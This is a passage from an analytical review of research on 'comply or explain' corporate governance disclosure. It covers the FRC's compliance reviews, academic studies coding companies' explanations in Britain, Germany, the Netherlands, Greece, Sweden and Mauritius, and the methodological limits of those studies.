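Chance could account for much of the increase in samples this small. If both years' samples were simple random draws, the rise of 14 percentage points would have a 95% margin of error of about 13 points, so the true increase could be anywhere from 1 to 27 points. The fall from 28 to 25 the year before could easily be chance. The 2026 review was also the first under the 2024 Code, and companies' duties had changed in some areas.

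The FRC regards 39% as broadly consistent with a longer-term pattern in which about a third of companies deviate, according to Macfarlanes' *Corporate Law Update* (2026). The last three reviews roughly fit that pattern, but the average across all seven years in the table is 48%.

Deviating companies usually follow most of the Code. Of the 63 in 2023, 33 departed from a single provision and 14 from three or more. Many deviations are also short. In 2024 the FRC counted 11 companies that had returned to compliance within the year, three that gave a date for doing so, three that promised to comply but gave no date, and nine that did not indicate their plans.

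### Deviations that companies did not disclose

Undisclosed deviations make the figures for full compliance too high. One company in the 2020 sample had a chair who had been on the board for more than 20 years, but it did not acknowledge that this deviated from the nine-year limit.

The clearest count of undisclosed departures is for Provision 38, on pensions. In 2023, 36 companies disclosed a departure from it, and the FRC found another 11 that had departed from it without saying so. Nearly a quarter of the departures the FRC identified were therefore undisclosed. If all 11 companies were among the 37 that claimed full compliance with the code that year, at most 26 fully complied.

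These 11 companies disclosed their pension arrangements in the pay section but did not call them deviations, so an investor who relied on the compliance statement would have missed them. All 11 published a date by which their executives' pensions would be fully in line, and seven explained that one executive's already were. The FRC found far fewer undisclosed deviations in 2024, mostly because companies had improved their reporting or fixed their pensions by then. Its figures don't show how much each contributed.

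The number of undisclosed deviations the FRC finds also depends on how strictly it reads the Code. Under Provision 41, a company should describe the work of its remuneration committee, including any discussion with the workforce about how executives' pay fits with everyone else's. The FRC holds that a company cannot claim compliance if no such discussion took place. Some boards may have read the provision more loosely and claimed full compliance in good faith.

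The FRC works from published reports, so it can catch only deviations that leave some trace in them. Its counts are therefore minimums and don't measure how much decoupling there is.

### Is an explanation better evidence than compliance?

In 2026, the FRC claimed that explaining is evidence of better governance than ticking boxes. This went further than its position a few months earlier, when it described clear and meaningful explanations as just as valid as compliance and often more insightful (FRC, 2025). The Commission is more cautious still, and says only that departing from a code could in some cases help a company govern itself more effectively.

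In its stronger claim, the FRC compares companies that have thought about their boards with companies that have ticked boxes, and that claim is hard to dispute. An investor, however, has to compare a company that reports a deviation with one that reports compliance, without knowing how much thought either has given to the matter. In the 2020 sample, 70 of the 74 deviations lacked a high-quality explanation, so an investor who picked one of the 74 at random would probably not have found the careful reasoning the FRC has in mind.

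Many deviations also reveal little about a board's judgement, because the board did not choose them. Apart from the pension contracts, nine companies in the 2025 sample departed from the provision on audit committee composition, mostly because of a temporary gap, often after a change of directors. An honest explanation of such a gap is useful to investors, but it does not show that the company is better run than one whose directors all stayed.

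The FRC once treated high compliance as a sign that comply or explain worked. In the FRC's *UK responds to European Commission's Recommendation*, its director of corporate governance, David Styles, defended the British system by citing a survey in which 94% of large and medium-sized listed companies complied with all or nearly all of the Code in 2014. In 2023, the FRC instead treated a growing number of deviations as a sign that the system worked. The FRC is responsible for the Code, so it has some interest in interpreting either result favourably.

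The FRC's reviews could not settle the question anyway, because they assess what companies write and not how well their boards work. Someone would have to compare deviating and complying companies on a measure independent of their explanations. The FRC also draws a new sample each year, so its counts do not show whether a company that deviates for several years updates its explanation or repeats it.

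A specific explanation plausibly gives investors more information than a bare statement of compliance. Smurfit Kappa's shareholders knew when their chair was due to leave and who was looking for a successor, which a company with a chair in her fourth year might not have published. But an informative explanation can describe poor governance. The FRC's 2025 review includes an example on Provision 21, under which boards should have an outside reviewer assess their performance at least every three years. In the weak version, a company says that it used an anonymous questionnaire instead and considered this sufficient. In the version the FRC prefers, the company says that an outside review was due in 2021 but the board put it off each year because so many directors had changed. It adds that the board carried out internal reviews for 2022, 2023 and 2024 with the help of an outside survey, and will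 decide on a method for 2025. This version is much more informative, but it also shows that the board was at least three years late with its outside review and still had not promised to hold one, whereas the company with the questionnaire may have missed only one.

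## What companies write when they deviate

Academic researchers have examined the wording of explanations more closely than the FRC has, in one case by following the same companies from year to year. Three research programmes have sorted British companies' explanations into categories, and one also covers German companies. All three found that many companies gave no real reason for deviating, but their figures differ widely, largely because the researchers defined a good reason differently.

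### The same companies over six years

Faure-Grimaud and colleagues followed 245 companies from the FTSE 350, an index of the largest companies on the London market, from December 1998 to June 2004. They left out financial companies because other regulations also affect how those companies govern themselves. They checked 1,286 annual reports against eight recommendations in the code of the time, such as separating the roles of chair and chief executive and limiting executives' notice periods to a year. They found 1,576 deviations in 10,288 checks.

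They classed an explanation as specific if it contained verifiable facts about the company and as general if it did not.

| Category | Share of deviations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | The company does not comply and gives no reason |
| General | About 60% | Rentokil Initial (1998): executive contracts of more than 12 months are in the company's best interests |
| Specific | About 20% | GlaxoSmithKline (2002): executives have two years' notice, with restrictions on joining competitors, to protect the company's intellectual property |

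The GlaxoSmithKline example shows how lenient the top category is. A reader could check the notice period and the restrictions, but whether the company needed two years rather than one is a matter of judgement, which the researchers did not assess. The longer period also benefited the executives.

A long explanation could still be general. In 2004, the supermarket chain Morrison had no non-executive directors, audit committee or formal remuneration committee. It went through these gaps one by one and described what it did instead, such as having the whole board monitor internal controls. But it never explained why a large listed company should have no outsiders on its board.

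Explanations were best for the recommendation to name a senior independent director. More than 40% of them were specific, compared with roughly 20% for most other recommendations and 14% for the one on nomination committees. Companies also gave more varied reasons for not naming one. Some feared dividing the board, while others said they already had strong non-executives. On remuneration committees, many companies simply asserted that the recommended membership was not in their interest, or that the chair or chief executive should belong to the committee. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues regard variety in the reasons as important to quality, which makes sense if deviations are meant to suit different circumstances.

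The share of specific explanations rose from 2001 onwards because companies with poor explanations switched to compliance faster than the others. Hardly any of the rise came from companies improving what they wrote. Most companies kept their first explanation until they complied, and the researchers did not see companies move from a general explanation to a specific one before complying.

Suppose ten companies deviate, eight with general explanations and two with specific ones. If four of the eight then comply, the share of specific explanations rises from 20% to 33%, although no company has improved its explanation. Any study that compares the average quality of explanations in two years has this problem when compliance is also rising.

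The theory of explanation as ceremony predicts that wording will stay the same over time, so these repeated explanations are fairly good evidence for it. Some of the companies may have been right to repeat an explanation because their circumstances had not changed. But most of the companies that had been complying and then stopped gave no explanation at all. This is harder to excuse, because something had presumably changed and the board should have been able to say why. Excluding explanations of temporary problems, such as a chief executive's resignation, Faure-Grimaud and colleagues found only one company in the whole sample that gave a specific, verifiable reason.

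### Reasons about the company and objections to the code

A board that thinks a recommendation is wrong for every company has a real reason for deviating, but its explanation may not mention the company's own circumstances. The three-category scheme has no obvious place for such an explanation. Seidl and colleagues developed a more detailed scheme from the explanations companies gave.

One study read the statements published in 2006 by the 130 largest companies listed in London and the 130 largest in Frankfurt. After exclusions, the sample had 129 British and 128 German companies. Their statements contained 708 deviations, roughly 140 from British companies and 570 from German ones.

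Two of the researchers separately read 50 passages, drew up categories and compared them. They then separately coded another 100, added some categories and merged overlapping ones. They coded the remaining passages separately and discussed the results. The table below groups their categories and gives each group's share of the explanations in each country. The first two examples are invented.

| What the company wrote | UK | Germany | Example |
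|---|---|---|---|
| The deviation only | 15% | 39% | We have no nomination committee |
| The alternative, without a reason | 17% | 8% | The whole board chooses new directors |
| An empty reason | 9% | 9% | CeWe Color: the company will maintain its existing practice |
| A reason from the company's situation | 52% | 22% | The chair has left, so the chief executive is temporarily doing both jobs |
| An objection to the recommendation | 7% | 19% | Fresenius: publishing each executive's pay makes it harder to vary pay by performance |
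| A legal or general practical problem | 1% | 2% | EM TV: performance-related pay for supervisory board members may be unlawful |
| Something unclear | 0% | 1% | |

The law partly explains the difference in the first row. German law at the time required companies to name their deviations but not to give reasons, although the code recommended giving them. British companies had to give reasons, yet in almost a third of cases they only named the deviation or described what they did instead. Seidl and colleagues allow that describing the alternative might be an implicit justification. For example, a reader who learns that the whole board chooses new directors may be able to guess that the board is small.

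Supporters of comply or explain argued for flexibility mainly so that companies could deviate for reasons specific to their situation. In Britain, these reasons were often temporary problems. Of the 26 British companies without the recommended proportion of independent directors, 11 gave a temporary reason specific to the company. British companies also cited other circumstances, such as Burberry's separation from its parent company, GUS. In Germany, some smaller companies explained that their supervisory boards had only three members, so there was no point in setting up committees. Readers can check this short explanation and see at once why the recommendation does not fit.

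Very few companies in either country cited their industry as a reason for deviating, although some experts had expected this to be common. Seidl and colleagues infer that a single code can suit companies in every industry. This seems right for the recommendations in these two codes, most of which concern boards, pay and reporting and have little to do with what a company makes.

Over half of the German objections to the code itself concerned three recommendations: that companies publish each executive's pay, set an age limit for supervisory board members, and include a deductible in their directors' liability insurance, so that directors would pay part of any claim themselves. Companies objected that the code called for a suitable deductible without defining one. Seidl and colleagues point out that directors also had a personal interest in not paying it.

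An investor learns little about a company from an objection of this kind, since any other company could make it too, but the objection can help the people who write the code. British companies persistently refused to follow a rule that kept chairs off remuneration committees, and the code's writers eventually accepted that chairs could be members. If the companies had given no reasons, the writers would have found it harder to tell whether the rule was bad or many companies were just reluctant to follow it.

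The percentages also depend on counting each deviation separately. The consumer goods company Henkel cited its unusual legal form to justify 15 deviations, roughly two thirds of the German explanations that rely on company structure. Counting by company would make this reason look much rarer.

### Explanations as claims to legitimacy

Seidl, Sanderson and Roberts later revised their study as *Applying the 'comply-or-explain' principle* (2013), which covers 715 deviations by the same number of companies as the earlier version. They sorted the explanations into 12 categories in three groups: deficient explanations, explanations specific to the company's context, and principled objections. They also added the theory that companies use explanations to make their actions legitimate, and looked for the tactics companies use to do this.

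When a code recommends something different from an arrangement a company was content with, that arrangement looks abnormal, and outsiders who cannot watch the board at work may think worse of the company. The company can accept that the recommendation is sound and claim to be an exception, or argue that the recommendation is wrong. If it does neither, it can still point out that it has been open about the deviation.

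This theory helps explain statements that are puzzling under the economic account. CeWe Color's statement that it would maintain its existing practice did not help investors value the company, but it showed that the board knew about the recommendation and had responded to it. That may have been enough for readers who only checked for a response.

Shrives and Brennan (2015), in *A typology for exploring the quality of explanations for non-compliance*, reject this interpretation. They argue that a company that deviates and explains is doing what the code permits, so it has no legitimacy problem. In their view, a problem arises only if the explanation is missing or defective, or if the company falsely claims to comply.

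They are right about the rules, but legitimacy in Meyer and Rowan's sense depends on what outsiders accept, and outsiders may disapprove of something the rules allow. Shrives and Brennan nearly concede this when they suggest that companies in Britain may no longer see explaining as a legitimate option. Boards that believe this have a reason to write defensively even when the code allows them to deviate.

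Neither side can use the text of explanations alone to settle why companies write them. A board that wants to look respectable might give the same true and detailed reason as one that only wants to inform investors.

### Seven characteristics of quality

Shrives and Brennan examined more than whether a company gave a reason. They drew seven characteristics from earlier research and international accounting standards, and used them to assess the explanations of FTSE 350 companies in 2004/5 and 2011/12, each the first year under a new version of the British code. They excluded investment trusts, a few other companies, and companies that claimed full compliance. That left 204 companies with 438 explanations in the first period, and 125 companies with 208 explanations in the second.

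| Characteristic | Measure | 2004/5 | 2011/12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Companies with explanations at the start of a separate governance report | 54% | 63% |
| Comprehensiveness | Companies that give the provision's number alongside a description of the deviation | 36% | 58% |
| Copying | Matches with other texts, for one provision | Few clear results | Few clear results |
| Length | Average number of words | 74 | 87 |
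| Complexity | Average Flesch readability score (higher is easier) | 22.7 | 23.3 |
| Complexity | Average use of the passive voice | 29% | 27% |
| Specificity | Explanations specific to the company | 45% | 40% |
| Attestation | Auditors who raised a concern | 0 | 0 |

To count as specific, an explanation had to give reasons relevant to the company's circumstances, for instance by naming a director and stating their years of service. A general explanation could have applied to several companies. In the remaining cases, 30% in the first period and 27% in the second, the explanation was inadequate or missing. A typical case was a company that had stopped deviating before the end of the year and did not explain why it had deviated.

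In 2011/12, readers could find companies' explanations more easily and could more often see which provision each one concerned. There is no sign of a similar improvement in the reasons given. The share of specific explanations fell from 45% to 40%, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Among the 100 largest companies, however, it rose from 39% to 51%, while among the next 250 it fell from 47% to 35%.

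The smaller companies' explanations also became longer, from an average of 71 words to 83, while fewer of them were specific. This counts against using length as a measure of quality, because a board can put effort into adding general reassurance that leaves investors no better informed. Shrives and Brennan defend the measure, arguing that boards have an incentive to say little about a deviation and that a longer text suggests more effort. They consider 100 to 199 words the best range but admit that their length bands are somewhat arbitrary.

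The auditors' silence cannot help a reader tell a good explanation from a bad one, because every company got the same result on this characteristic. Auditors had to review companies' disclosures on only nine provisions, and they did not have to assess the reasons. Shrives and Brennan call the review a ceremonial exercise of little apparent value, and found several auditors who referred to an outdated version of the code.

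As a remedy, the researchers propose that companies publish a table at the start of the governance report. For each deviation, the company would name and summarise the provision, give its own reason, say how its approach still ensures good governance, and say whether it intends to comply later. The auditors or the FRC would check that all the parts were there. The table would make explanations easy to find and missing reasons obvious. The researchers also expect it to make explanations more specific. That is more doubtful, because a board can write in a table as easily as in a paragraph that an arrangement is in shareholders' best interests.

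### What software can measure

Shrives and Brennan used software for three of their measurements. The Flesch score depends only on the length of sentences and words:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

Nearly all the explanations scored as difficult or very difficult to read. However, long words lower the score, and governance vocabulary has many of them. "The remuneration committee has two independent non-executive directors" is clear to any investor but scores below zero. The researchers acknowledge that the low scores may partly reflect the subject and the wording of the code.

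Researchers measured the passive voice because it lets directors avoid saying who made a decision. For example, a board that writes "the Code has not been complied with" doesn't mention itself. This is a sensible concern, especially when a director benefits from the deviation. But the measure is crude for a single explanation, because about 80 words make only a few sentences and one passive verb can change the score a lot. A passive sentence can also give a good reason for deviating.

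To look for copying, Shrives and Brennan took 32 explanations of why one person was both chair and chief executive and ran them through Turnitin, a program that universities use to detect plagiarism. Twelve partly matched other companies' explanations, but the overlap came from phrases the companies had all taken from the code. Over a third matched student essays, apparently because students had quoted the companies. Shrives and Brennan found it hard to draw conclusions from these results.

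Software that matches strings of words will miss much boilerplate. One company may write that an arrangement is in the company's best interests and another that it serves shareholders well, in sentences that share almost no words. Researchers could use a language model to identify such equivalents and to code many thousands of reports, where two people manage a few hundred. They would still have to compare its coding with that of careful human readers, and they could not establish from an annual report alone whether the stated reason was true.

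### Persuasion

Shrives and Brennan (2017), in *Explanations for corporate governance non-compliance*, studied the rhetorical strategies companies use to persuade readers that explaining is better than complying. They coded explanations by meaning rather than by counting words. They found that companies used more rhetoric in 2011/12 than in 2004/5, and they thought the strategies were more likely to mislead readers than to give convincing reasons.

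In 2001, the same person was chairman and chief executive of Wilson Bowden, a housebuilder in the earlier sample by Faure-Grimaud and colleagues. The company said that its board still considered the code's requirements satisfied, and that the combined role did not disadvantage shareholders. The first statement presents a deviation as compliance, and the second is a conclusion with no supporting argument.

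Rhetoric is not always a bad sign. According to Board Agenda, a company that deviates needs to persuade readers that its other safeguards work as well as the recommended ones, and even an honest board with a strong case has to choose how to put it. Evidence that companies use more rhetoric is therefore less worrying than evidence that their rhetoric misleads readers. Misleading rhetoric is also harder to establish, because a coder who works from the text has to infer both the facts and what readers came to believe.

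*Explanations for corporate governance non-compliance* suggests that its typology could be used wherever companies must give reasons for not following principles or rules.

### How far to trust the counts

Faure-Grimaud and colleagues found that about 20% of British companies' explanations were specific between 1998 and 2004. Shrives and Brennan put the figure at 45% for 2004/5, and Seidl and colleagues found that 52% of the explanations published in 2006 referred to the company's situation. The studies differed too much in scope and criteria for these figures to show rapid improvement. The first team studied eight recommendations and required verifiable facts. The second covered the whole code and included financial companies. The third studied only the largest companies and counted conflict with international practice as a reason from the company's situation, though it could equally be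 an objection to the code.

The standard used to judge explanations affects the results at least as much as the sample does. In a 2006 study that Shrives and Brennan summarise, Pass judged only whether explanations were acceptable. Of the 50 companies sampled, 11 had deviated without an acceptable explanation. This looks much better than the other results, but one reader may accept an explanation that contains nothing another reader could check.

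Readers who apply the same standard may also disagree. Shrives and Brennan found that the FRC had praised as succinct an explanation that they considered limited and general. Researchers can measure this problem by having two people code the same texts and calculating how far their agreement exceeds what chance would produce. Suppose both coders put 20% of explanations in the "none" category, 60% in "general" and 20% in "specific". They would agree 44% of the time by chance (0.2² + 0.6² + 0.2²). If they actually agree 80% of the time, the usual measure, Cohen's kappa, is

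(0.80 − 0.44) / (1 − 0.44) = 0.64

where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Seidl and colleagues describe how they worked out their categories together but report no rate of agreement. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues call their scheme easy to replicate without reporting a test. The difference between no explanation and some explanation is probably reliable in both studies. A difference of a few percentage points between general and specific explanations may only reflect where the coders drew the line.

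Specific explanations can also be false. Arcot and Bruno, whose data Faure-Grimaud and colleagues used, checked the facts in explanations where they could and found that some were inaccurate. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues do not say how many. Even an accurate fact may not be the board's real reason, but the board would still get full credit when its explanation is coded for specificity.

It is a mistake to mark down an explanation for being short if it is good enough. Shrives and Brennan concluded from their pilot study that a company could not adequately describe the circumstances of a deviation in fewer than 30 words. Most investors would not need many more than the 20 words in this invented example: "Our chief executive died on 3 October; the chair is doing both jobs until her successor starts on 1 February." A company would need far more words to explain an unusual arrangement that benefits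 the chair and has no end date.

All three programmes left out deviations that companies did not disclose. This could make the sample look better or worse than British companies as a whole, depending on what explanations those companies would have written. It also makes comparisons over time harder, because an increase in false claims of compliance would remove some explanations from the count.

Seidl and colleagues note that a board can also explain itself at the annual meeting or privately to its large shareholders, so an empty explanation in the annual report does not prove that those shareholders were uninformed. Faure-Grimaud and colleagues reply that a company able to convince investors in private could publish the same reasons at almost no extra cost, and that telling only some shareholders carries legal risks. Their reply is persuasive for reasons such as a director's illness or a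 temporary vacancy on a committee. It is weaker when a board wants an experienced chair to stay on because it doubts the chief executive, since it could hardly publish that reason.

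## Why some explanations say more than others

The British research shows that some companies explain their deviations much better than others, but mostly doesn't explain why. Researchers in other countries have examined whether the quality of explanations varies with companies' ownership, size and legal duties. They mostly measured correlations, so their results suggest causes but don't establish them.

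### Who reads Dutch explanations

Hooghiemstra (2012), in *What determines the informativeness of firms' explanations*, looked for features of Dutch listed companies that predict how informative their explanations are. The sample was 331 annual reports for 2005 to 2009, and only eight showed full compliance with the Dutch code. The average report had nearly six deviations. About 14% of these had no explanation, 47% had a generic one and 39% had one specific to the company. Hooghiemstra found no significant change in these numbers over the five years.

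Explanations were more informative at companies with concentrated ownership or more investment analysts following them. There was weaker evidence that companies with strong boards wrote better explanations. Companies with more debt wrote worse ones. Having institutional investors, such as pension funds and insurers, made no apparent difference. This raises a doubt about comply or explain, because the Cadbury Committee relied mainly on these institutions to hold boards to account.

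Hooghiemstra measured ownership concentration by squaring the stake of each shareholder with at least 5% and adding the squares. A company with one 50% shareholder scores 0.25 (0.5²), while a company with five 10% shareholders scores 0.05 (5 × 0.1²). Large shareholders own half of each company, but only the first company has a single owner who gains a lot from a better board.

Such an owner has good reason to read the governance statement and complain if it is empty, which would explain the association. But a company with a large shareholder also has something specific to write about. If a board reports that the founder's family holds 50% and therefore nominates two directors, it will get credit for giving a fact about the company, even if the family never reads the report.

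The result for analysts is ambiguous too, because they may press companies for better explanations or may prefer to cover companies that are already open. Hooghiemstra also tried a larger sample of 448 reports, using membership of the AEX, the main Amsterdam share index, in place of the number of analysts. The results were similar, but AEX membership reflects a company's size as well as the attention it gets, and large companies can afford more people to write their reports. A cleaner test would look at companies that lose an analyst because a broker closes, which is unrelated to anything the companies wrote. Researchers could then check whether those companies' explanations became vaguer.

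The characteristics Hooghiemstra measured accounted for only 12% to 16.5% of the variation in how informative companies' explanations were. Most of the variation therefore comes from other factors, which could include who drafts the report.

A flexible code leaves a company free to choose but uncertain about what outsiders will accept. Hooghiemstra and van Ees (2011), in *Uniformity as response to soft law*, found that 126 listed Dutch companies largely complied with their code, possibly because they feared for their reputations. The companies tended to adopt the same recommendations and to give similar arguments for rejecting the others. Hooghiemstra and van Ees think this uniformity goes against the logic of a code, and that stricter rules may be necessary.

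The two Dutch studies are easier to reconcile than they look, because an explanation can be specific to a company and still use a common argument. Dutch companies often deviated on executive pay. Suppose that many of them had signed contracts with their executives before the code existed. Each could name its own chief executive and the date the contract ends while making the same argument as the others. Something like this happened later in Britain, where many companies departed from the provision on pensions because of existing contracts. Similar arguments are therefore weak evidence that companies treat explanations as a ceremony.

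### Copied explanations in Greece

Copied wording is better evidence than similar arguments that an explanation is a formality. In *Does the "capstone" of the "comply or explain" system work in practice?*, Thanasas, Kontogeorga and Drogalas (2018) looked for imitation in the 2017 statements of 162 of the 202 companies on the Athens Stock Exchange. The statements contained 1,211 deviations from the Greek code, an average of seven and a half per company.

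The researchers found that companies tended to imitate each other, and that some, mainly small ones, copied other companies' phrases word for word. They concluded that managers at these companies wanted a reasonable justification on record and were not trying to describe their company's actual situation. This fits the theory of mimetic pressure and is clearer evidence of copying than Shrives and Brennan got from plagiarism software in Britain.

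Verbatim copying shows that companies did not write their explanations independently, but it does not show where the wording came from. Two small companies may employ the same law firm, which gives both its standard paragraph. This is no better for investors, but a regulator could improve many explanations at once by persuading a few law firms to change their templates.

A copied explanation can also be true. The German companies' explanation that a board of three does not need committees is as useful in the tenth report as in the first. Copying is a problem when the explanation does not fit the company that copied it, so a researcher would ideally check each copied reason against the company's circumstances.

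Thanasas and colleagues studied a single year because the economic crisis had led many Greek companies to suspend trading in their shares, so earlier years would have covered a different set of companies. This was reasonable, but it meant they could not see whether a company had copied its explanation from the start or had later replaced a better one with a copied one.

Nerantzidis (2015), in *Measuring the quality of the “comply or explain” approach*, scored 144 Greek listed companies on 52 items for 2011 and rated their explanations for the recommendations they did not follow. Average compliance was 35%. Nerantzidis reports that of the remaining 65%, "the 40.95 per cent provides no explanation at all". Companies therefore gave no explanation for 41% of their deviations if this figure is a share of the practices they did not follow, or 63% (40.95 / 64.73) if it is a share of all the practices.

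Even the lower figure is more than double the 17% that Faure-Grimaud and colleagues found in Britain. Differences in method may explain some of the gap. Nerantzidis examined companies' websites as well as their governance statements and went through a fixed list of practices, so a company that neither followed a practice nor mentioned it could count as having failed to explain. Most of the British studies left out undisclosed deviations.

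These Greek companies do not fit the theory of ceremony very well, because a company that follows a third of the recommendations and often gives no reason for ignoring the others does not even appear to follow the code. The companies that copied explanations in 2017 at least kept up that appearance, but the two studies used different samples and methods, so they do not show a trend.

Nerantzidis wants auditors to play a larger part in checking governance statements, and scored the companies much as an auditor testing for compliance might. The results suggest that an outsider can find many missing explanations from published documents alone, but they do not show that companies write better explanations when auditors check them. To test that, researchers could use the fact that British auditors review only some provisions, and compare a company's explanations for those with the rest. Any difference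 might not be due to the auditors' review, however, because companies may find deviations on audit and internal control easier to explain than a chair's lack of independence.

### Sweden and the disagreement between countries

The most favourable results come from Sweden. In *More than two decades after the Cadbury Report*, Achtenhagen, Inwinkl and colleagues (2018) examined the 241 companies listed in Stockholm in 2014. About half deviated from the Swedish code, and 71.8% of the explanations were informative. The researchers concluded that comply or explain is effective in Sweden and that other European companies could learn from these explanations.

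| Country and years | Sample | What the researchers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1998–2004 (Faure-Grimaud and colleagues) | 1,286 reports | Specific, verifiable reasons | About 20% of deviations |
| Netherlands, 2005–2009 (Hooghiemstra) | 331 reports | Reasons specific to the company | About 39% of deviations |
| Greece, 2011 (Nerantzidis) | 144 companies | No explanation | At least 41% of practices not followed |
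| Sweden, 2014 (Achtenhagen and colleagues) | 241 companies | Informative explanations | 72% of explanations |

The table cannot be used to rank the four countries. Achtenhagen and colleagues judged explanations in light of the Swedish code, and much of the difference between Britain and Sweden could come from the researchers' standards, as the differences among the British studies probably did. The gap between Sweden and Greece is probably too wide to explain this way. It is hard to think of a reasonable standard under which the Greek statements would rank higher.

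Compliance rates are just as hard to compare. In Sweden about half the companies followed the whole code, while in the Netherlands almost none did. Yet Hooghiemstra and van Ees describe Dutch companies as largely compliant. These findings can both be true, because a company can follow most of a long code and still deviate somewhere.

Researchers also disagree about what happens to explanations as compliance rises. In Britain the average explanation improved because companies that explained poorly were quicker to comply. *Exploring The Quality Of Corporate Governance Disclosure*, a study of governance reporting in Mauritius, summarises conflicting results from elsewhere. Cankar and colleagues observed in 2010 that the quality of disclosure fell while compliance rose, but Senn found in 2018 that companies were explaining significantly more of their deviations. These results can all be right,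 because the average quality of explanations would fall if the companies that explained well were the first to comply.

### Does it help to put the duty in statute?

Almost every country in these studies has some binding duty to report, so researchers cannot simply compare law with voluntary practice. The OECD's *The corporate governance and institutional framework* notes that countries combine laws, regulations and codes in different ways, and that listing rules often contain some of the binding requirements. In the Netherlands, company law refers to the code.

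Galle (2014), in *‘Comply or explain’ in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and the UK*, applied one method to all five countries, which avoids the problem of different standards. The sample was 237 sets of annual accounts for 2005 to 2007, or about 16 per country per year if divided evenly. Companies mostly complied with their codes, but their explanations for not complying were insufficient. Company size and how long the country had used comply or explain predicted both the level and the quality of compliance.

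The result for time is weak evidence that experience helps. Five countries provide only five starting dates, and Britain's was by far the earliest. Anything else unusual about Britain, such as its investors or its listing rules, would look like an effect of experience. Since British companies rarely improved their explanations, any effect of experience probably arose mainly because companies with poor explanations began to comply.

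Companies can give poor explanations even when both the target and the duty to explain are in statute. The Dutch Civil Code set a target of 30% women on the boards of large companies and required any company that fell short to explain why in its annual report. Galle (2016), in *A closer look at the Dutch gender quota*, read the reports of 52 listed companies for 2012 and 49 for 2013. The share that did not mention the quota fell from 21% to 18%, or from about eleven companies to nine, which is too small a change to mean much. The companies that admitted missing the quota gave only clichés as reasons. Galle concluded that the duty to explain is inadequate without further measures, including sanctions.

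This is good evidence that a statute alone does not produce substantive explanations. It does not show that statutes make no difference, because no comparable group of companies followed a voluntary version of the same rule. The subject may also have made companies unusually evasive, since a board that did not look very hard for female candidates would probably rather write that it appoints the best person for the job than admit this.

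What a legal duty requires may matter more than its source. In 2006, when British companies had to give reasons for deviating and German companies did not, disclosures without reasons were much more common in Germany, although the two countries also differ in many other ways. German law has since started to require reasons, so researchers could compare the same companies' statements before and after the change. They would learn more from this than from another comparison between countries.

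The gap between Greece and Sweden is further evidence that the legal text only partly explains such differences. Although their national laws and codes differed, both countries were subject to the same European minimum requirement, and Swedish companies appear to have taken it much more seriously. A legal duty also does not guarantee high compliance with the code itself, since average compliance in Greece was 35%.

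What the authorities check may also matter. According to Hooghiemstra, the Dutch financial markets regulator verified only that annual reports contained a governance statement, and did not assess its quality. A separate committee monitored the code, but mainly to find ways to improve the code itself. Under this arrangement, Dutch companies gave some explanation for most deviations but a specific one for fewer than half. Perhaps they supplied little more than the regulator checked for. To test this, researchers would need a regulator that began checking the content of explanations for some companies before others.

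### Apply and explain in Mauritius

Supporters of "apply and explain" hope it will reduce boilerplate. When only deviating companies have to explain, an explanation looks like an admission of fault, and boards may write as little as they can. Explaining carries less stigma if every company has to do it. But a company with nothing unusual to report still has to write about every principle every year, and may well reuse the same standard text each time.

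Mauritius switched from "comply or explain" to "apply and explain" with a code that took effect in July 2017. Under the earlier code, some companies had published no compliance statement, and others had written brief statements with little or no explanation. The new code has eight principles, and companies must also explain any material deviation from the guidance under them.

*Exploring The Quality Of Corporate Governance Disclosure* covers 86 annual reports of companies on the Mauritian stock exchange, 47 for 2018–19 and 39 for 2019–20. The researchers used three of Shrives and Brennan's characteristics of a good explanation: specificity, location and comprehensiveness. For specificity, they checked each report against a list of 97 items, such as who sat on the audit committee and how often they attended. The score is the number of items disclosed divided by the number expected. A company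 without a board charter could still earn the point for that item by explaining why it had none.

Scores averaged 0.59 in both years and ranged from 0.19 (18 of the 97 items) to 0.80 (78 items). The committee responsible for the code found a similar range, from 24% to 81%, when it scored 21 companies itself. Companies averaged about 80% on the principle they disclosed most about, and disclosed less about audit and how they appoint directors.

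Readers also had trouble finding the information. In 2019–20, only about 54% of companies put all their explanations in the governance report, while 38.5% scattered them through the annual report. The old code had told companies to use a governance report, but the new one did not specify a place. In 2018–19, fewer than 40% of companies both arranged their explanations under the eight principles and made clear whether there was anything they had not applied.

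The researchers conclude that the promised advantages of "apply and explain" have not yet appeared in Mauritius. Their figures show only that many companies were still disclosing little two to three years after the change. They did not score the same companies under the old code, so they cannot tell whether, or how much, reporting has improved since then. The average score barely changed between the two years they studied, but the second year had fewer companies.

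The index is also a poor measure of boilerplate. It records only whether a piece of information appears, so a company could score highly with sentences that could apply to any company. The researchers separately found what they call symbolic disclosures, which give an impression of commitment without much content, but the scores do not measure how common these were.

Their example of a substantive disclosure comes from the hotel company Lux Island Resorts. Its board had only one executive director because the company had separated its hotel properties and operations from the business that managed them. The board thought a strong management presence was important and was considering appointing a second executive. An investor learns the cause of the problem and what the board might do about it, but not when. However, comply or explain would also have required the company to explain this departure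 from usual practice, so the example is little evidence that the new approach leads companies to disclose more than they would have under the old one.

Mauritius also complicates the results on ownership and size. Families control many of its listed companies, so those companies should do well if concentrated ownership were enough to produce informative reports. Size made no significant difference in either year, and smaller companies had the highest scores in 2018–19. Galle, by contrast, found that size predicted quality in five European countries. The Mauritian sample was so small, though, that the researchers could easily have missed a moderate effect of size.

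They did find a significant difference between industries in 2018–19. They attribute the high scores in finance to the demands that other regulators place on banks and insurers. This fits the idea that supervision improves disclosure, but the difference between industries was no longer significant the following year. Some of the lowest scores belonged to companies in the exchange's "foreign" category, which may pay less attention to local guidelines.

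South Africa may soon provide a better test. King V has replaced companies' own formats for apply and explain with a standard one, so researchers will be able to compare the same companies' reports before and after the change. If the new reports are easier to search but give reasons as general as before, the format was not the main problem.

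## How shareholders and markets respond to deviations

Researchers have studied share prices, profits and shareholder votes to see whether investors distinguish between good and bad reasons for deviating from a code. They have learned a fair amount about whether companies that comply perform better, but much less about whether investors read the reasons, because most studies measure only how many recommendations a company follows.

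### When good returns excuse a deviation

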